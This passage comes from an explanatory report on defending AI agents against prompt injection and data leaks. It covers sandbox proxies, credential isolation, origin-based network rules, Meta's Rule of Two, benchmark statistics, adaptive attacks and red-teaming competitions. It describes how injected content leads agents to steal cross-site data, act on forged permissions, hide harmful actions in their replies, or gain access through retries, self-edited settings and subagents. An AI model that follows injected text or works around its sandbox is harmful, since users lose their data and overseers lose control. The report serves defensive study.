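An allowlist also fails if the agent can bypass the software that enforces it. Claude Code's optional sandbox addresses this for shell commands. The operating system blocks sandboxed commands, and any scripts or programs they start, from connecting to the network directly. They have to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections and checks each destination against an allowlist that starts empty.

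Requiring connections to go through a proxy breaks some legitimate programs. Most database drivers, for example, don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to an allowed site. Users can exempt particular commands, but those commands then run with the user's full access.

The sandbox can fail to protect data in several other ways:

- It covers only shell commands. Claude's web-fetching tool follows separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox.
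- When a command fails, Claude may try it again outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve this, but an existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry. Users and administrators can turn retries off.
- The proxy relies on the site name that the program supplies and by default doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that a program may therefore be able to reach a site that is not on the list.
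- The sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on but it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless another setting prevents this.

Network limits also depend on file limits. If an agent can change startup files or its own settings, it may be able to give itself more access the next time it runs. The sandbox blocks changes to many of these files, but users can turn that protection off.

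Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends putting the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program if it will run unattended without permission prompts. The same limits then apply to the web-fetching tool and local MCP servers. Some tools may still connect from another computer. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers using its agents API to set network rules according to where each tool's connection starts.

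### Browsing without the user's logins

Another way to limit a leak is to give the agent access to less data. Trail of Bits, for example, recommends a separate browser without logins. This protects the user's accounts, but an injected instruction can still make the agent leak anything in the conversation, because the separate browser can connect to the web.

When a task needs an account, Trail of Bits suggests letting users log in again inside the separate browser. This is inconvenient, and it puts that account back within the agent's reach. Alternatively, developers could build a tool for each service, such as Gmail, but they might need dozens, and the agent would struggle with unfamiliar sites.

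Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested agents that share the user's logged-in browser. A page from one site can contain a frame from another, and the browser's same-origin policy normally stops either from reading the other. An agent that reads both can carry data between them. The researchers used this to steal data across sites through ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. They also found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the conditions for the same attack if an injection succeeded.

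The tests took place in late January and early February 2026, according to *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, the University of Washington's summary of this research. The researchers conclude that the same-origin policy in these browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. In a browser without logins, a frame would usually contain nothing private to steal.

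### Credentials the agent never sees

An agent often needs a key or token to use a service, but another program can hold it for the agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes this arrangement for agentic workflows, which run agents automatically on code repositories. The agent runs in a container behind a firewall. Its calls to the language model go through a proxy, and its calls to MCP tools go through a gateway in a separate container. ByteByteGo's *The Security Architecture of GitHub Agentic Workflow* reports that GitHub loads access tokens only into the containers that need them, never into the agent's own. A misled agent should therefore not find these tokens by searching its files and logs.

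Claude's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token in a separate proxy and give the agent more limited credentials. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. Codex's approach is simpler, but the agent can't use any service that needs those secrets.

On a user's own computer, Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the real credential. When a command sends a request to an approved site, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real credential. The command can use the service without holding the credential, so it can't print the credential or save it to a file.

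The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to substitute the real credentials, and the user has to list every credential. Unless the user specifies which sites should receive a credential, the proxy will supply it to any site on the allowlist. To hide only part of a file, the user supplies a pattern that identifies the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, the default setting can leave the real file readable.

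Hiding a credential prevents an attacker from stealing it, but the attacker can still use it through the agent. Aident notes that GitHub's protections cannot make a credential with too much access harmless. An agent that can read every private repository remains dangerous even if it never sees its access token.

### A same-origin rule for agents

Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule that limits connections according to what the agent has already read. It adapts the browser's same-origin policy. An origin is, roughly, a website, which browsers identify by its protocol, hostname and port. The software keeps a list of the origins of every page and attachment in the chat, and each file counts as a separate origin. The rule then has three parts:

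- With no origins on the list, the agent may send requests anywhere.
- With one origin, it may send requests only to that origin.
- With several, it may send no requests, because the software can't tell which origin influenced the model.

If O is the set of origins loaded so far, the agent may send a request to origin r only if

O ⊆ {r}

Suppose a user wants help booking a hotel.

| Step | Origins already loaded | Does the rule allow it? |
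|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the hotel's website | None | Yes |
| The agent opens the room prices on the same site | The hotel | Yes |
| The agent tries to open a review site | The hotel | No, because the hotel's page could have caused the request |
| The user attaches a PDF with travel dates | The hotel | Yes, because attaching a file sends no request to a website |
| The agent tries to book a room on the hotel's site | The hotel and the PDF | No, because either one could have influenced the request |

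The rule also stops an agent from comparing prices at two shops, opening an emailed link to another site, or reading a PDF and then looking something up. Web search is especially awkward because the results contain text from many sites. Trail of Bits would treat a search as loading several origins and allow it only when nothing else is loaded. If the software applied this literally, the agent could search but could not open any results.

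Trail of Bits calls the approach flexible but says its design needs more research. The rule works well for tasks on a single site, such as finding and ordering a product, but for research across the web it is almost as restrictive as having no network access.

The rule would also fail to stop some leaks within a single site. In the Instagram attack that Trail of Bits demonstrated, private messages could have left through Instagram's chat, because the rule would still allow requests to it. The proposal also has no separate rule for subagents. All the agents would have to share one list. Otherwise, a parent that had read a malicious page could send data out through a new subagent whose list was empty.

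Google's browser agent uses a less restrictive scheme. For each task, Chrome keeps one set of sites the agent may only read and another it may also act on. Google says a separate gating function decides which of the planner's proposed sites are relevant to the task. Dataconomy's *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (2025) quotes Google as saying data can pass only to sites in the second set. CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* adds that Chrome also checks addresses the model writes itself.

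In December 2025, Google announced a scheme that limits an agent to two sets of sites: those it can only read and those it can also act on. An agent could, for example, read a review site and then book on a hotel's site. The protection depends on the gating function keeping irrelevant sites out, and any site the agent can act on can still receive data. Shortly after the announcement, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome met the conditions for cross-site theft.

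### The Rule of Two

A developer can also decide which restrictions an agent needs by looking at its powers together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

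If a task needs all three properties, the agent should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule builds on Willison's trifecta but is broader, because its third property includes any change the agent can make, not only sending data.

Meta gives an example of an agent with each pair of properties. A travel assistant reads untrusted content and has access to private data, so Meta limits its ability to act and communicate externally by requiring confirmation for bookings and letting it open only addresses from trusted sources. A web research assistant reads untrusted content and can communicate externally, so it runs in a browser without the user's logins and has little private information. An internal coding agent can access sensitive systems and make changes to them, so it reads only material from approved authors.

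An agent can sometimes change which pair of capabilities it has during a session. For example, it might research a topic on the web, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. It must not get the connection back, because by then its context may contain both an injection and private data.

Willison found the rule a solid way to think about the problem but later objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe. An agent with both can do harm even without private data, for example if an injected instruction makes it vandalise a public page. An exception for this pair would fix the problem, but Willison noted that it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

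The objection doesn't weaken the rule much as a defence against data theft, because an agent with no private data has little to leak. Meta also says the rule doesn't cover threats such as spam, or less serious effects of prompt injection such as misinformation. A larger concern is that the rule applies to one session, and Meta treats a fresh context as a new session. Splitting the properties among subagents could therefore satisfy the rule without preventing a leak, as it could with Willison's test.

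### Network controls in current products

The vendors' controls differ in what they restrict. The Codex details below are from May and June 2026.

| Product | Main limit on connections | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, on the user's computer | Optional sandbox with a proxy and an initially empty allowlist | The web-fetching tool and local MCP servers connect outside the sandbox |
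| Codex, on the user's computer | No network for commands by default, with an optional proxy and allowlist | Web search has its own setting and can use live pages |
| Codex, in the cloud | No internet after setup by default, with an optional allowlist and limits on request types | Setup scripts have full internet access |
| ChatGPT | A check of each address against a public index, with optional Lockdown Mode | Connected apps may still send data, depending on the account and settings |
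| Chrome's agent | Separate sets of sites to read and to act on | Sites in the second set can receive data |
| GitHub's agentic workflows | A firewall, a gateway for tools and a proxy for model calls | A workflow that may post publicly can reveal what it has read |

For the last case, GitHub gives the agent read-only permissions. A separate stage called safe outputs handles the agent's proposed changes, and an AI checks for threats. GitLost shows that the protection these layers provide still depends on how much the workflow can read and where it may post.

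Anthropic and OpenAI both document that subagents inherit the sandbox settings of the parent coding agent. In Claude Code, these settings apply to shell commands but not to the web-fetching tool, so a subagent, like its parent, can still connect through that tool. OpenAI lets developers restrict an individual Codex subagent further, for example by making it read-only.

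## Testing whether the controls hold

Product documentation describes what a control should do. To show that the control works, developers offer a proof about a model of the system, a score on a fixed benchmark, or the results of attacks that people or programs adapted to the defence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | No attack can break a stated property, provided the assumptions hold | Whether the real software meets the assumptions, and whether the property prevents the harm in question |
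| Benchmark score | How often a fixed set of attacks succeeded | Attacks outside the set |
| Adaptive attacks | That someone can break the defence, and roughly how much effort it takes | Whether a better attacker would succeed where these failed |

### Reading a proof

Only a proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but two "provably secure" systems can guarantee different things. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that multi-CaMeL has control-flow integrity, which lets untrusted data determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. They compare this with a stricter property from Garby and others, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Under that property, changing the untrusted inputs must not change the probability of anything an observer can see, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Multi-CaMeL would not satisfy this property because an observer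 may be able to see which branch ran.

The software may also differ from the model in the proof. Garby and others found that the original CaMeL could leak information when it retried a failed program, because a policy might block one attempt and allow another depending on the data. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry, so it avoids this leak, but it inherits the interpreter's failure to detect some dependencies. A reviewer therefore needs to know exactly which property was proved, what assumptions the proof makes, and whether anyone has checked them against the code in use.

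### What zero successes in 949 trials means

On the MultiAgentDojo benchmark, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded against multi-CaMeL. That doesn't mean the true success rate is zero. For n trials with no successes, the method that Peters-Gill and colleagues used gives a 95% confidence interval with an upper limit of

z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / (949 + 3.84) ≈ 0.4%

where z is 1.96. If each attack had a 0.4% chance of success, 949 independent attacks would all fail only about 2% of the time, so a much higher rate is unlikely. But a rate of 0.4% would still mean about 40 successes in 10,000 attacks.

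The trials were also not fully independent, because they reuse the benchmark's 35 attacker goals. If attacks with the same goal tend to succeed or fail together, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the benchmark can't show whether multi-CaMeL improved this model's security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the undefended result as evidence of general robustness, because stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed.

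Another benchmark gave a very different result for the same model. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5.

A change of setting can have a similar effect. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. In a graphical environment with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced that chance to 57.1%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) likewise describes a low failure rate when attacks came directly through chat and a higher one when they came through tools and outside content.

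*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successes in 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. By the same formula, the upper limit on the success rate is about 2.7%. The original count was two successes in 158, but both came from a task whose correct answer had changed during the experiment, so the researchers excluded tasks without a valid target. That seems reasonable, but a reviewer should look for such exclusions, because here they changed the result to zero. The researchers do not claim that the agents are immune. They suspect that the models had learned to reject attacks like their handwritten ones, and that attacks found by automated search might do better.

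Even a large number of failed attempts doesn't rule out a successful one. Commenting on a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed, Willison (2026) still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

Benchmarks have also fallen behind research on attacks. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on prompt injection attacks and found that 14 used automated optimisation to search for effective text. Defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on handwritten templates.

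### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how misleading it could be to test defences against a fixed set of attacks. The researchers tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some were designed to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output from a model. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work, then refined it using the system's responses. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

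Adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the time. One defence marked untrusted text and another repeated the user's request. These two had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. Attack success against a model trained to resist injections rose from 2% to 96%. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either.

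Attackers also did better when they knew how a defence worked. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. An automated search for attacks beat it 76% of the time without details of its design and 95% of the time with full details. Tests that keep a defence's design secret from the attackers may therefore overstate the defence's strength.

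These success rates are not comparable because Nasr and colleagues generally followed each defence's original test procedure. All 12 defences also depended on a model's behaviour, so the results are not evidence against a label check or a firewall in ordinary code. The results show that a failed attack is good evidence that a defence works only if the attacker made a serious effort. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers try to break their own defences and make it easy for others to try.

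They also warn against relying on a model to judge whether an attack succeeded, because attacks can fool the judge too. They checked every success by hand.

### Red-teaming frontier models

Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan organised with AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. They succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once.

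In each scenario, the agent was partway through a legitimate task, and the participant controlled part of one email, file, web page or other outside source. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply hid what had happened. Software checked the action, and a model usually judged the reply.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
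| Lowest success rate | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Highest success rate | 8.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Agents using tools | 4.82% |
| Agents operating a computer | 3.13% |
| Coding agents | 2.51% |

A model can be vulnerable in many scenarios even when few attempts succeed. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, although only one attempt in 200 worked. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of attacks.

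Participants could see how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted about 68,000 of the 272,000 attempts. The success rate was about 3% of all attempts, or about 13% of submissions.

Attacks that beat the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, were especially likely to work on others. When the researchers reran 44 of these attacks on other models, between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones, so a developer who tests only with attacks collected from an easier target could get a reassuring result even if their own model is vulnerable. General ability was a poor guide to resistance because its correlation with attack success was weak and not statistically significant.

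Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers usually know less, but they may be more skilled or use better tools, so they could exceed these rates. OpenAI later trained a model called GPT-Red to find attacks and tested it on a copy of this competition. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. By contrast, in an earlier comparison by Nasr and colleagues in 2025, people succeeded in every scenario and an automated search succeeded in 69%.

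Newer models did better but still sometimes failed. In the July 2026 figures Schneier published, Claude Opus 5 was the most resistant model tested. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. A reviewer should therefore check how many attempts the attacker was allowed for any reported rate, especially if a real attacker could send many emails.

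*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that security tests have to keep changing because attackers tailor their methods to particular targets and defences. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. That technical report also describes a three-week bug bounty against production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model and its tools. Testing the harness is closer to what a reviewer needs, because a model's score doesn't show whether the harness would have blocked a harmful action.

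### Whether models can ever resist every injection

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (reported in Fortune, 2025). *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives a reason that would apply even if a model could perfectly separate instructions from data. If an email asks an agent to arrange a travel refund and states that the head of the department has approved it, the agent still has to find out whether the head really approved it.

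The argument uses contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. The relevant details include who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and under what conditions it may move. An attacker can lie about any of these, and the action would be appropriate if the lie were true.

The formal version compares two situations in which the agent observes exactly the same thing, o. In one, the approval is real and the agent should act. In the other, an attacker invented it and the agent should not. Let p be the probability that the agent acts when it observes o. It then makes each kind of mistake with the following probability:

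- it carries out the attack with probability p;
- it blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p.

The two error rates always add up to 1, so at least one must be 50% or more. Better training can change p, but it can't make both errors rare.

The theorem does not prove that such a pair of situations exists in every system. If the agent can check the approval in a trusted record, it can tell the two situations apart and the theorem doesn't apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy, because any one method of checking covers only some of the claims an attacker can make. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

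Another test used an email assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. An automated attacker wrote emails containing false claims about permission and revised them after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated a stranger's claims about what the user had permitted as if they had come from the user. The best emails also worked on three other models, in 63.3% to 92.6% of cases.

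The assistant's standing instructions told it to send appropriate emails without asking the user first. The test therefore left out an obvious safeguard, since asking would have been one way to tell real permission from fake permission.

#### The case for enforcement outside the model

Designers of controls outside the model argue that the model doesn't have to resist every injection if other software can stop the harmful action. In the *Silent Egress* experiment, for example, a simple allowlist blocked every attempted leak. Dziemian and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their competition and call for system-level defences that limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling them.

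The theorem still holds despite this reply, because it applies to any policy, whether a model or ordinary code carries it out. Software that has only the same unverified email can't tell whether the approval is real either. But it can reliably set p to zero for a dangerous action, though this will block some legitimate requests. It can also get better information, for example by verifying the sender's identity cryptographically or asking the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest combining a model that reasons about context with a system that verifies claims.

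The reply is strongest for data theft, because a rule that only authorised readers may receive a document doesn't depend on whether an email is true, as long as the list of readers is correct. The reply is weaker for tasks such as approving refunds, where the agent has to act on what outsiders tell it.

### What a review should check

Testing should start by checking that label coverage is complete, because a missing label may not cause any visible error. If the software treats unlabelled output as public, as Microsoft's Agent Framework does, a leak would appear in the log as an ordinary permitted call. A gap can also appear when two tools handle the same data differently, as Antigravity's file reader and terminal did. The review should cover every tool that can reach the data and any memory the agent keeps between sessions.

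A tester can check whether enforcement happens outside the model by counting attempted leaks separately from successful ones. If every attempt succeeds, nothing outside the model is blocking them. If the test records no attempts, it shows only that the model behaved well, and the control may never have had to block anything.

The same checks must apply to every subagent and to the messages between agents. Otherwise, a subagent may be able to take an action that the software blocks for its parent, and text from a web page may enter a subagent's instructions with no record of its source. Testing agents one at a time can miss both failures.

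Security tests should also measure how much legitimate work the agent completes under the same settings, because an agent that refuses everything would score perfectly against attacks. Such an agent would have a low attack success rate, but also a low completion rate when no attack is present. A review should measure cost too, because Wang and colleagues found that defences that monitor or restrict an agent's actions could cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent.

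A review should include tasks that require the agent to engage with suspicious content, because the attack rate alone may not show that the agent has become worse at them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked a model and a version of it trained to resist injections to summarise about 4,300 emails containing injections and report anything suspicious. Neither model sent an unauthorised email, but the original reported 89.8% of the injections and the trained version reported only 54.6%.

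Finally, logs need to show where the data in each action came from. The agent's reply to the user is not enough, since most of the successful attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition had to leave a reply that concealed them. A list of tool calls is better, but it might show that the agent emailed a document to a certain address without showing whether the address came from the user or from a web page. Dziemian and colleagues also say that these histories are often too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Systems such as NeuroTaint reconstruct the missing links after a run, but they can miss some, so it is safer to record the source when the data first arrives.
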